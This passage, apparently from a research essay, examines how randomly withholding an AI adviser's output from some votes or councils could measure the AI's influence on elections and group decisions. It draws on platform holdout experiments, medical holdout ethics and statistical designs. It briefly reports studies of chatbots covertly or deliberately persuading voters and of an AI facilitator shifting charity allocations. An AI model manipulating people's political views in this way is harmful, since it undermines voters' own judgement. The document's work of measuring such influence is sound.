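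In six of the seven countries, the algorithm amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. In Germany, the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. But when the researchers compared individual politicians, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians share audiences. If the algorithm doubles every politician's reach, a party whose members all gain the same new readers gains less overall than one whose members gain different readers.

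These figures measure what people saw, not whether anyone changed their mind or their vote. They probably also understate the algorithm's effect because of interference, since users in the control group saw posts that users with the algorithm had chosen to share. The control group also still received personalised recommendations in search results, trends and notifications.

Another limitation is that Twitter used the differences between the two groups to improve its algorithm, so the experiment changed the treatment it was measuring. Something similar could happen with erasure if developers trained an AI on the differences between erased and assisted votes. An estimate from ten years of votes would then average over many versions of the AI, some of which would exist only because of earlier results.

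### Switching an algorithm on and off

Erasure takes an AI away from people who have already been using it, so it matters whether the AI's influence ends when its output is removed. A study of X (formerly Twitter) suggests that some influence may remain.

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid users in the United States to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three-quarters had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment. Random assignment therefore switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others, while the rest kept the feed they had.

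Among people who started with the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (p = 0.004). These users were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. Their party allegiance did not detectably change.

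Switching the algorithm off did not produce the opposite shift. The index changed by only 0.02 standard deviations (p = 0.45), with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06. This interval excludes a reversal even half as large as the shift from switching the algorithm on. Low power can't explain the result, since three times as many people had started with the algorithmic feed.

One explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so those activists would still appear in it after the algorithm was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues checked this with a browser extension that recorded what participants would see on each feed. In the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was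 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had never switched. However, only 599 participants ran the extension at the end of the study. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

The evidence for persistence is indirect because no participant went through both switches during the study. People who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who accept the default, for example in how much control they want over what they read, and may react differently to the same posts. Reweighting the two groups to match in age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that unrecorded differences could contribute to it.

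### What a single erased election leaves in place

If the explanation is right, a single erased election after years of AI use does not restore an uninfluenced electorate. A voter who has consulted an AI for ten years may have found news sources, formed opinions and joined organisations because of it. Erasure stops new AI output about the election but does not undo these earlier effects.

Suppose 48% of voters would support a proposal if the AI had never existed. Years of its output have added 4 percentage points to that support, and its output on this proposal adds another 2.

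| Voters | AI's output on earlier votes | AI's output on this vote | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI | Withheld | Withheld | 48% |
| Erased for this vote only | Shown | Withheld | 52% |
| Assisted | Shown | Shown | 54% |

A researcher who compares erased with assisted votes finds an effect of 2 points, although the AI's total influence is 6 points. The 52% majority in favour is a correct AI-free outcome for that vote, because nobody saw the output. But the proposal would have failed without the AI's earlier influence.

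Withholding output for longer before each vote would help if old influence fades. Suppose the accumulated 4 points halve every six months once the output stops. After a month without the AI, about 3.6 points would remain, and it would take about 20 months for them to fall to 0.4. Nobody has measured how quickly an AI's political influence fades, and some of it, such as party membership, may hardly fade.

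### Measuring accumulated influence

Google developed a way to separate the immediate effect of a change from its accumulated effect, to find out whether people who see many poor search ads learn to ignore ads in general. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a design in which two groups see the same altered ads on any given day. One group keeps the same users throughout, while the other is drawn afresh each day from users who normally see the standard ads. Because the ads are the same that day, any difference in how often the groups click must come from what they saw before.

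Another option is to give everyone the same ads after the test ends and see whether the groups still behave differently. This is simpler but produces no results until then, which may be months away. The accumulated effects were strong on smartphones, where Google reduced the number of ads by about half over two years.

The two-group design could work for local government. One group of councils would never receive an AI adviser's output, and the other would receive it except on randomly erased votes. Comparing the first group with councils in the second whose output was erased for a vote would estimate the accumulated influence. Comparing councils within the second group that had the output for the same vote with those that did not would estimate the immediate effect.

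However, running a test for longer with a fixed group adds limited precision, because differences between its members persist from day to day. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (Li and Yu, 2024) examines how much precision YouTube gains from longer tests with the same users. The variance formula is the same as for regions voting in one election, with days in place of regions and ρ as the correlation between the same users' results on different days. After 14 days, the confidence interval for the number of daily users was on average only 24% narrower than after one day, whereas new users every day would have made it 73% narrower. Those figures imply a ρ of about 0.55, so even an endless test would narrow the interval by only 26%.

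If ρ were 0.5 for councils, following the same holdout councils through 40 votes would narrow the interval by about 28%. Drawing new councils for every vote would narrow it by 84%, but would measure only the immediate effect. To measure the accumulated effect precisely, researchers need more councils in the holdout, because following the same councils for more years helps much less.

### How long experiments go wrong

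*Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) warns that flaws in a long test may affect its result more than the feature does. One flaw is that many websites recognise visitors by a cookie, a small file in the browser, and people who clear their cookies can land in the other group on their next visit. Microsoft therefore advises using cookies only for short tests. Suppose a test has two equal groups, and 30% of users clear their cookies and get a new assignment. Half of them switch groups, so 15% of each group now came from the other group. If the effects of their original group persist, the measured long-run difference shrinks by 30%.

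Facebook and Twitter avoid most of this problem by assigning accounts to groups. Councils are even easier to track, but their members change, and a councillor who has relied on the AI elsewhere brings the AI's influence into a holdout council.

People who leave can distort the results more than people who switch. Suppose half of a platform's users value it at $20 a month and half at $40, for an average of $30. Ads then reduce everyone's valuation by $5, and those who now value the service at $15 leave. The remaining users value it at $35, so the average in a survey would rise by $5 even though ads made the service less valuable to everyone.

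Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this at Facebook. The median user in each group had held an account for more than 11 years, and the medians were only 11 days apart. They then imagined adding enough long-standing users to the holdout group to close that gap. Even if all those users had the lowest or the highest valuations, the difference between the groups would not have been significant.

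The problem can also affect what a firm decides to launch. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) describes how an algorithm that greatly helps one segment of users and slightly harms another can look like an improvement in a short test, yet damage the platform over time as the second segment leaves. Similarly, councils that miss the AI most might demand to leave the holdout, and the ones that remained would be those it influenced least. Researchers should count every council in the group it was originally assigned to, as with the Indonesian villages that switched procedure.

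The tests that run for years aren't a random sample either. The experts in the workshop reported that teams usually end a test early when the effect is very large, good or bad, so the tests that last tend to have modest effects. A legislature might likewise abandon erasure after one alarming result, which would leave a record mostly of periods in which the AI seemed harmless.

Long tests also interfere with other tests. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* notes that they occupy users whom the firm could assign to something else and can delay changes to the product. At Twitter, being in the treatment group affected whether a user could take part in tests of related features. A platform with billions of users can easily spare half a percent of them, but a country that reserves ten of its 50 regions for a permanent holdout has only 40 left for studying anything else about the AI.

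### From users to collective decisions

The most useful feature to copy is persistent random assignment, because measuring the AI's accumulated influence requires people or councils that have never had it. Both platforms also managed with very small holdout groups. A small share is enough when the total is large, as it is for some collective decisions. If an AI advised all but a random 0.5% of the 15,000 villages that the Indonesian programme financed each year, the holdout would contain 75 villages. For a choice like the one between roads and other projects, the minimum detectable effect would be about 16 percentage points, compared with 40 in Olken's experiment.

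Holding out the same share of referendums would be useless, because 0.5% of 40 is less than one. The Facebook survey's precision depended heavily on its number of respondents. With 40 respondents, half of them from the holdout group, the minimum detectable effect would have risen from $3.18 a month to about $109, more than three times what the service was worth to the median user.

Platforms also observe their users every day. Huszár and colleagues could repeat their comparison on each of 137 days, while a country with an election every four years would need more than five centuries to observe as many results. Even Google had what Hohnhold and colleagues called "extremely small data" when it tried to predict long-run effects from short-run ones, because each study lasted about three months and supplied one data point.

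Users also affect one another much less through the ads they see than citizens do through politics. But the Facebook result applies only to one user losing ads while everyone else keeps them. If ads disappeared for everyone, the products on sale, their prices and the posts on Facebook could all change. Likewise, the AI would still affect a region without it by influencing national parties. A national electorate can't have its own permanent holdout, because withholding the AI from all voters for good would leave no assisted votes for comparison.

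Timing may be the hardest condition to meet. Twitter set up its control group when it introduced the algorithm, so the members had never used a personalised feed. A government that plans to give town councils a new AI adviser can do the same by randomly choosing the holdout councils before any council receives advice. A new holdout for general-purpose chatbots would include many people whose opinions the chatbots may already have changed.

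## What does withholding cost, and which rate is best?

Voters in an erased referendum, like councillors in a holdout group, go without whatever help the AI would have given them. Each additional erasure makes the estimate of the AI-free outcome more precise but deprives the group of that help once more. Choosing a rate therefore requires measuring the added precision and the lost help in the same units.

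### A model from medicine

Doctors decide whom to treat using risk scores, which use medical records to estimate a patient's chance of falling ill. Patients with high scores get treated, which often prevents the illness. If developers then update the score with these patients' results, the people who most needed treatment appear to have been at little risk. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. A score of 30% can prompt a moderate treatment that brings the risk to exactly 30%. The score then looks accurate, but the patient gets less treatment than a 50% risk calls for.

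Their solution closely resembles erasure. Out of N patients, a random n receive no score. Developers update the score using only those n patients' results, and doctors use the new version for everyone else. The total cost is

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from n held-out patients. The cost could be the number of people who fall ill, for example.

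Four conditions guarantee a single best holdout size. The cost k₁ must not depend on n. k₂(n) must fall as the holdout grows, because the score becomes more useful, and each extra patient must reduce k₂(n) by less than the one before. There must also be a break-even size M, below which patients would do better without the score. The best holdout is larger than M, because a smaller one would leave patients worse off overall than if nobody had a score.

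Risks also drift over time, so one update isn't enough. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that with a holdout, the excess cost compared with a perfect score can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is now the number of patients per year. To achieve this, developers update the score about N^(1/3) times a year and hold out about N^(1/3) patients each time, for a total of about N^(2/3) patients a year. The costs of drift between updates and of errors in the score grow at the same rate. If N rises a thousandfold, the excess cost rises a hundredfold, so the excess cost per patient falls by nine-tenths. If developers never update the score, or update it with patients whom it influenced, the excess cost grows at least in proportion to N. The theorem describes large populations and is of little use for 40 referendums, but it suggests that holdouts add the least cost per case where cases are plentiful.

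The paper's main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy with high blood pressure. A score called ASPRE helps doctors decide which women should take aspirin to prevent it. In a population of five million with an update every five years, N is about 400,000 pregnancies. The best holdout size was 10,271 pregnancies, or 2.6% of N, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method, which assumes less about how the score improves with data, gave 13,313. The expected number of cases was almost the same for both (8,172 and 8,164), so a moderate error in the holdout size seems to make little difference.

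Those case totals are probably too low, because the formula assumes treated women keep 37% of their untreated risk, while the trial it relies on found 63%. This mistake should affect the best holdout size less, since that size depends on ratios between costs.

### The best rate when decisions are rare

For a group, N is the number of decisions and n the number of erasures. The simplest useful assumption is

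k₂(n) = a + b/n

where a is the cost per decision with the best AI help possible, and b/n is the extra cost of having only n erased votes to learn from. Substituting this into the total cost gives

ℓ(n) = (k₁ − a)n + bN/n + aN − b

The first term grows with every erasure and the second shrinks. The total is lowest where one more erasure adds exactly as much to the first as it takes from the second, so k₁ − a = bN/n². The best number of erasures is therefore

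n* = √(bN/(k₁ − a))

Substituting the break-even size M = b/(k₁ − a) simplifies the result to n* = √(MN) and the best erasure rate to √(M/N). If M is 4, for example, an AI informed by four erased votes is no better than having no AI.

| Decisions (N) | Best number of erasures | Best rate | Share of the AI's possible benefit that the group keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 96% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 64% |
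| 40 | 12.6 | 32% | 47% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 63% | 14% |
| 4 or fewer | All | 100% | None |

When N falls by a factor of 100, the best number of erasures falls only by a factor of 10, so the best rate rises tenfold. With four decisions or fewer, the group would run out of decisions before it had learned enough to make the AI worth using, so no rate below 100% is optimal.

Erasing too little is riskier than erasing too much. If one unit is the most that AI help can save on a single decision, the group with 100 decisions could save up to 100 units. It loses 36 of them at the optimum of 20 erasures, 42 with 35 erasures, and 81 with only five. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also recommend erring towards a larger holdout.

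The right value of M for votes is unknown, but a group can estimate it from σ, the standard deviation of its results. The variance of the AI-free mean is σ²/n, which has the same form as b/n. Suppose developers use the erased votes to correct the AI's influence, and the harm from any remaining distortion grows with its square. Then

M = (σ/e)²

where e is the error that would just cancel out the value of the AI's help. For referendums on mixed subjects, σ is about 12 points. If voters would accept an error of 6 points in return for the AI's help, M is 4 and the best rate for 40 referendums is 32%. If they would accept only 3 points, M is 16 and the best rate is 63%. The more a group values the AI's help compared with accuracy, the fewer erasures it should make.

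### When the best rate is zero

Holdouts are worthwhile in this model only because later decisions use what the legislature learned from earlier ones. It could retrain its AI on the erased votes, correct for the bias they reveal, or stop consulting the AI. If it only publishes the estimate, k₂ never falls and the best erasure rate is zero. Citizens may still value knowing how much an AI shifts their votes, but that value has to be added to the calculation separately.

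Timing matters for the same reason. Evidence from an erasure in the last of 40 referendums comes too late to be used in the other 39. This is a reason for a higher rate in the early years, though not 100%, because a comparison also needs assisted votes from the same period.

The formula also assumes that the AI is useless until the group has erased some votes. A risk score with no data behind it is useless, but a general-purpose chatbot may be helpful from the first day, and old voting records may already show what the group chose without AI. If those records are worth as much as ten erased votes and M is still 4, the best number of erasures becomes

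n* = √(4(N + 10)) − 10

This gives a rate of 11% for 100 decisions and 10% for 40. For 15 or fewer it gives zero, because too few later decisions remain to make up for what an erasure loses. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also treat this case separately. When a score is already useful without a holdout, they add a condition, roughly that the holdout improves the score enough to outweigh the help the held-out cases lose.

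Rarity therefore raises the best rate if the group needs erased votes before it can use the AI safely, and lowers it to zero if the AI is already good enough.

### What groups lose without AI

How much an erasure costs depends on how useful the AI would have been, and recent experiments give very different answers for different tasks.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine turns people's written opinions into a statement the whole group might accept, then revises it in response to their criticisms. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), an experiment with 5,734 people, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* puts that preference at 56% of cases, where 50% would mean no preference. AI-mediated discussions also reduced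 disagreement, while discussions without a mediator did not. Withholding the AI may therefore do little harm to an assembly that has a good human mediator.

The largest measured benefit comes from a task with a correct answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three were asked to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others didn't, and the group could identify the right candidate only by sharing them. In some groups, an AI facilitator, which wasn't told the right answer, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued against early agreement. All three members chose correctly in 56.5% of groups with the AI and 32.6% of groups without it.

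If real decisions resembled this task, each erasure would lead to about 0.25 additional mistakes, so four erasures in 40 decisions would lead to about one, and twenty to about five. These figures are rough, since a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 to 41 percentage points. Part of the gain may also reflect agreement instead of judgment, because only unanimous groups could count as correct, and groups with the AI were much more likely to be unanimous.

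Most political questions have no correct answer to check against, so researchers assess the quality of the discussion instead. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied 391 groups of three, whose members spent seven minutes examining their own views with a chatbot, answering written reflection questions without AI, or watching an unrelated video before discussing a policy. Discussions after the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than discussions after the video, enough to move a typical group from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The written questions had almost no effect.

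The same AI model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so its scores might have favoured groups that had talked to it. Li and colleagues found that the scores agreed well with those of a second model and with human ratings of 108 messages. They also found that participants who used the chatbot changed their opinions before the discussion, while others changed theirs during it. Erasing the chatbot's output would therefore remove both the better discussion and the influence on opinion, and a study could not easily withhold only one of them.

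In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three divided real donations among charities, with and without an AI facilitator. The facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely, but participants preferred having it. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although participation was no more equal in the transcripts.

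The facilitator also changed where the money went. One version lowered the share for the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points (p < 0.001). Judging by the transcripts, it appears to have given unusual proposals more weight by repeating them in its summaries. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But a group that judged the AI by how much its members liked the discussion would overestimate what they lose through an erasure and overlook the change in allocation that the erasure prevented.

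### What voters lose

Voters without an AI can still read a leaflet or search the web, so the loss depends on how good those substitutes are.

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher compared California's official 144-page voter guide with a chatbot that drew its answers from the guide, before the November 2024 election. Among 1,463 participants, those with the chatbot answered in-depth questions about a ballot measure 18% more accurately and were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. A week later, when neither group could consult its source, both scored the same on a quiz. The chatbot had no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted. If these results generalise, voters in an erased referendum are somewhat less informed while they study the question, but seldom vote differently as a result.

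Semra Sevi and colleagues found a similar pattern among nearly 2,900 politically unaffiliated Americans under 35. A chatbot improved their knowledge of the parties' positions by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and 4 points on other issues, but had little effect on whom they intended to vote for, according to Macdonald (2026).

Web search may replace most of what voters lose from withholding. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports trials with 2,858 people in the UK in which participants learned almost exactly as much about political issues from a search engine as from a chatbot. This is encouraging for erasure only if voters can still search without AI summaries, which many search engines now put above the links.

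Some AI help may affect the vote itself. In a study described in Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, people with an AI voter guide chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely than people who used their usual sources did. Withholding such a guide would make voters less able to pick the candidate they agree with, and the AI-free outcome would reflect their policy preferences less accurately.

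### Lost help and avoided harm

The net loss from an erasure is the help it takes away minus the harm it prevents. Suppose an AI improves seven decisions in ten by 10 units each and worsens the other three by 20 units each. Over ten decisions, it does 70 units of good and 60 of harm, so the group loses one unit per erasure on average. If the harm were 30 units per worsened decision, the group would gain two units per erasure on average. In the model, k₁ would then be lower than k₂(n) for every n, and the best policy would be to withhold everything.

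Omissions can cause harm. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that ChatGPT and Google AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions before the 2026 midterms. Outright errors had disappeared in follow-up tests in three states, according to CyberScoop, but ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. A voter who relied on such a list might never consider some of the candidates.

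It can also come from persuasion, although estimates vary widely. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which six minutes with a chatbot trained to favour Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. By contrast, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment that enrolled 4,423 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. As its title indicates, the hidden persuasion barely changed their opinions.

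An erasure study can't separate help from harm on its own. If a referendum passes with 54% when voters see the AI's output and 50% when they don't, the 4 points could come from better information or from manipulation. The Habermas Machine raises the same difficulty. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that the machine's statements gave minority views too much weight after participants had criticised the first drafts. Some people would see this as protection for minorities, and others as a distortion. To estimate k₁ and k₂, researchers need other measures, such as quizzes on the facts or surveys months later asking whether people regret the decision.

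### Reluctance to go without AI

People who expect AI to help them may avoid decisions where they could lose access to it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this when it repeated an experiment on programmers (METR, 2026). In the first experiment, in early 2025, experienced developers took about 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. The second began that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers submitted each task before a random draw determined whether they could use AI for it.

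An increasing share of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. AI now appeared to save time, by 18% for developers from the first study and 4% for new ones, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks these figures are probably underestimates, because the missing developers and tasks were likely the ones that gained most from AI.

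The same behaviour would bias an erasure study of an assembly. Suppose an AI moves the vote by 10 points on complicated motions and by 2 on simple ones, and the assembly considers equal numbers of each. The average effect is 6 points. If members keep half of the complicated motions out of the scheme, the study's estimate will be about 4.7 points on average, and erasing more votes will not correct the error.

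Drawing at random after members submit their motions doesn't prevent this. METR's developers also submitted their tasks before the draw, but they knew it was coming and chose what to submit accordingly. A rule that covers every decision of a certain kind works better, and elections on fixed dates are especially hard to keep out. Members of an assembly can avoid the draw more easily, because they can delay a motion, split it in two or settle it in committee. METR expects reluctance to grow as AI improves, so a group would probably find it easier to agree to erasures before it depends on the AI.

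### The ethics of a random draw

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues admit that holdouts appear "ethically tenuous" in medicine, because some patients receive worse care for the benefit of others. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) detail the objections in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. Doctors have a duty to do what is best for each patient, including using an accurate risk score when one exists. Clinical trials can justify random assignment by *equipoise*, meaning that experts don't yet know which treatment is better. A holdout for a score that already works has no such justification. Volunteers also differ from other patients and would bias the updated score, so the holdout must include patients without asking them.

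Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing a holdout spreads the harm to everyone rather than avoiding it. Without a holdout, the score either goes out of date or is retrained on data from patients it has already influenced, and all future patients receive worse predictions. A holdout confines most of the harm to a small group. Chislett and colleagues accept much of this argument and point out that every option violates some ethical principle.

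High stakes alone don't settle the dispute. Chislett and colleagues expect an inaccurate score to be more dangerous when having no score is more dangerous. In the simple formula, multiplying every cost by ten multiplies both b and k₁ − a by ten, which leaves the best number of erasures unchanged. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that the argument for a holdout fails when a single loss is unacceptable, whatever the benefit to others. They describe this case as an infinite k₁. Even one held-out case would then make the total cost infinite, so people have to accept a less accurate AI.

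Several of the medical objections are weaker for group decisions. An assembly that loses the AI's help on one motion benefits from what it learns when it decides the next, whereas a patient whose score is withheld may gain nothing. The assembly can consent by voting in advance to adopt the scheme, without choosing which motions to include. Everyone can also see that the output is missing, while a patient may never know that a score existed. The evidence on AI in group decisions is mixed, so it is reasonable to say that experts are currently in equipoise. That justification would weaken if experiments consistently showed that AI helps.

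But the people affected by a decision are often not the people who made it. If a council decides without AI where to build a flood barrier and overlooks a weakness that the AI would have found, the residents suffer the flood damage. Most of them will never have agreed to the draw, and better decisions elsewhere in the town won't make up for their losses.

### Exempting emergencies

One compromise is to exempt the most dangerous decisions from withholding. Chislett and colleagues compare two medical scores to show which decisions might be exempt. SPARRA estimates the risk that someone in Scotland will need emergency hospital care within a year. Family doctors see it monthly and combine it with much other information, so withholding it is unlikely to cause immediate harm, and a holdout may be acceptable. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, which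 can kill within hours. Chislett and colleagues think withholding its alerts, even with consent, would be a "gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics".

A council could similarly exempt votes on evacuations or epidemics, but the estimate would then apply only to the remaining decisions. Suppose a council takes 200 decisions, 20 of them in emergencies. The AI moves the vote by 2 points on ordinary motions and by 12 in emergencies, when members have little time to form their own opinions. The AI's average effect is 3 points, but a study that exempts emergencies will estimate 2.

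Erasing emergency votes at a lower rate, instead of exempting them fully, would help only a group that has many emergencies. At 2%, the council would have a 67% chance of erasing no emergency votes in the whole period. Broader exemptions further limit the kinds of votes the estimate covers. A country that also exempts constitutional referendums and general elections, because it considers the stakes too high, will learn nothing from the study about the votes that matter most to its citizens.

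Officials should decide on exemptions before the draw, by a written rule, and without having seen the AI's output. Otherwise they could exempt a motion because the output favors their side, or because they have just learned that it would be missing. If officials restore the output after an erasure, researchers should still count the vote as erased, although this shrinks the estimate in the same way as interference. Leaving such votes out could bias the estimate, because the erased votes that remained would be those where officials cared least about having the AI.

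## Can the same precision be reached with fewer erasures?

Every erasure deprives a group of the AI's help, so it is worth learning as much as possible from each one. Statisticians have developed several ways to do this for medical trials and surveys, where observations are expensive.

Suppose 40 towns will each hold one vote over the next few years, on dates already fixed. The yes share has a standard deviation of 5 points, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting an AI effect of 3 points. A plain comparison can't achieve this, because even with 20 erasures it can reliably detect only effects of 4.4 points or more.

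### Matching similar towns

Part of the variation between towns is predictable. A researcher can pair towns that resemble each other in size, income and past votes, then flip a coin in each pair to decide which town votes without the AI's output. The estimated effect is the average difference within pairs. Whatever the two towns have in common cancels out, much as a national swing does when regions vote on the same day. With m pairs and a correlation r between the results of paired towns,

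standard error of the difference = σ√(2(1 − r)/m)

If r is 0.6, 20 pairs give a standard error of 1 point and a minimum detectable effect of 2.8 points.

Pairing still erases half of the outputs. The researcher can erase fewer by forming larger sets of similar towns and erasing one output in each. If r stays at 0.6, sets of three towns reach the 3-point target with 13 erasures. Four sets of ten would need only four erasures, but the minimum detectable effect would be 4.7 points, which is above the target but below the 7.4 points without matching. Larger sets are also harder to fill with similar towns, so r would probably fall.

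Imai, King and Nall (2009), in *The Essential Role of Pair Matching in Cluster-Randomized Experiments*, measured how much pairing improved precision in a trial of public health insurance in Mexico. They paired areas around local clinics by population, poverty, education and health facilities, then randomly chose one area in each pair for early access. For one kind of average effect on household spending, the variance of the estimate would have been 1.13 to 2.92 times as large without pairing. Across 67 outcomes, the median correlation between paired areas was 0.68 when larger areas counted for more, but only 0.20 when all areas counted equally. The 40 towns count equally, and with a correlation of 0.2, the smallest effect the 20 pairs could detect would be 4 points at best.

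Matching can reduce power when there are very few pairs. Six unmatched towns leave four degrees of freedom for estimating the spread of results, whereas three pairs leave two, which raises the threshold for significance from 2.8 to 4.3 standard errors. Imai and colleagues calculate that three pairs are better than six unmatched towns only if r exceeds 0.56, but they still recommend pairing whenever feasible. Their *Rejoinder* (2009) found that only 19% of 106 published experiments on whole communities or institutions had used pairing.

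Similar towns are often neighbours, so pairing them makes interference more likely. If 40% of the AI's influence reaches the erased town through its partner, a 3-point effect appears as 1.8 points on average. Pairs of neighbours with r = 0.6 then have slightly less power than unmatched towns that are far apart. The researcher must also keep the list of pairs secret, including from the AI. Otherwise, once one town has voted, anyone with the list knows whether its partner will see the output.

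### Subtracting a forecast

Forecasts can remove the same predictable variation without a partner for every town. Before the draw, the researcher records a forecast f for each town, perhaps from a poll or a statistical model. After the votes, the researcher subtracts each town's forecast from its result and compares the average difference in erased towns with the average difference in assisted ones. If the forecast is 58% and the town votes 60% yes, the comparison uses only the 2-point difference.

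More generally, the researcher can give the forecast a weight λ (lambda) and subtract λf. The variance of what remains is

Var(Y − λf) = σ² − 2λ · Cov(Y, f) + λ² · Var(f)

where Y is the result. This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), and substituting that weight leaves

σ²(1 − R²)

where R² is the squared correlation between forecasts and results, or the share of the variation that the forecast explains. The number of erasures needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so a forecast that explains 90% of the variation cuts it about tenfold.

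| Variation explained (R²) | Typical surprise | Erasures needed to detect 3 points in 40 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 points | Impossible (20 erasures detect 4.4 points) |
| 50% | 3.5 | Impossible (20 erasures detect 3.1 points) |
| 60% | 3.2 | 13 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 7 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 3 |

Some elections are this predictable. The errors of FiveThirtyEight's final presidential forecasts correspond to an R² of about 0.83. But forecasts based on economic fundamentals explain far less of the variance, and small towns rarely have polls.

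A model trained on old votes is an easier source of forecasts. Medical researchers similarly train a model on past patients and adjust a new trial for its predictions. *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (2020) proves that this makes the best possible use of the data in large trials under certain conditions, including that past patients resemble the new control group. When the model carries over imperfectly, the required sample shrinks only to (1 − R²ρ²) times its original size, according to *On the relevance of prognostic information for clinical trials* (2021). R² measures how well the model explains the past data, and ρ is the correlation between its predictions and the ideal ones. With R² at 0.9 and ρ at 0.8, the researcher saves 58% of the erasures, compared with 90% if the model carried over perfectly. Liao (2023), in *Prognostic Adjustment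 with Efficient Estimators to Unbiasedly Leverage Historical Data*, likewise found that differences between past and present data reduce the gain but do not bias the estimate.

The forecast must come before the draw, because a later poll will already include some of the AI's effect. If the AI moves the vote by 3 points and the poll already includes 2 of them, subtracting the poll leaves an estimated effect of 1 point.

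Combining a forecast with matching may add little precision, since both remove much of the same variation. *Inference in Cluster Randomized Trials with Matched Pairs* (2022) reports that the standard regression adjustment isn't guaranteed to improve the precision of a matched design.

### Correcting many forecasts with a few votes

To estimate the average AI-free outcome, a researcher can start from the forecasts for all 40 towns and use the erased votes to correct them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach for scientists who have many cheap machine predictions but few real measurements. Survey statisticians already knew the version for averages as the difference estimator:

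AI-free mean = average forecast for all towns + average of (Y − f) in the erased towns

Suppose the 40 forecasts average 52%. In the four erased towns, the forecasts are 49%, 55%, 51% and 57%, and the results are 48%, 51%, 51% and 54%. These four forecasts are 2 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 50%. The plain mean of the four results is 51%, which is higher because the forecasts in the four towns drawn happen to average 53%, 1 point above the average for all 40.

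If a forecaster makes the same mistake in every town, the estimate doesn't change. Adding 10 points to every forecast raises the average forecast by 10 and lowers the correction by 10, so the estimate is still 50%. Mistakes that differ between towns don't bias the estimate either. Every town has the same chance of being drawn for erasure, so the correction, averaged over all possible draws, equals the average error across all 40 towns.

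Poor forecasts reduce precision. If the forecasts vary by 5 points but are unrelated to the results, subtracting them raises the typical surprise to 7.1 points. The researcher would then need twice as many erasures as with no forecast.

The estimate is unbiased only if the draw is random and takes place after the forecasts are fixed. If a forecaster revises the model after seeing the votes in towns where the AI's output was erased, the model's errors can vanish in those towns but remain uncorrected in the others. The researcher must also keep the forecasts secret until after the vote, because they could influence voters as the AI's output might. A counterfactual oracle's answer could serve as the forecast, since erasure already hides it in the towns used to calculate the correction.

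Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, calculate how many real measurements the method saves. The share saved is roughly R² when there are far more forecasts than measurements, but 40 towns are too few for the full saving if the researcher wants to generalise to other towns. With an R² of 0.9 and four erasures, their formula gives a standard error of 1.1 points, compared with 2.5 without forecasts and 0.8 with unlimited forecasts.

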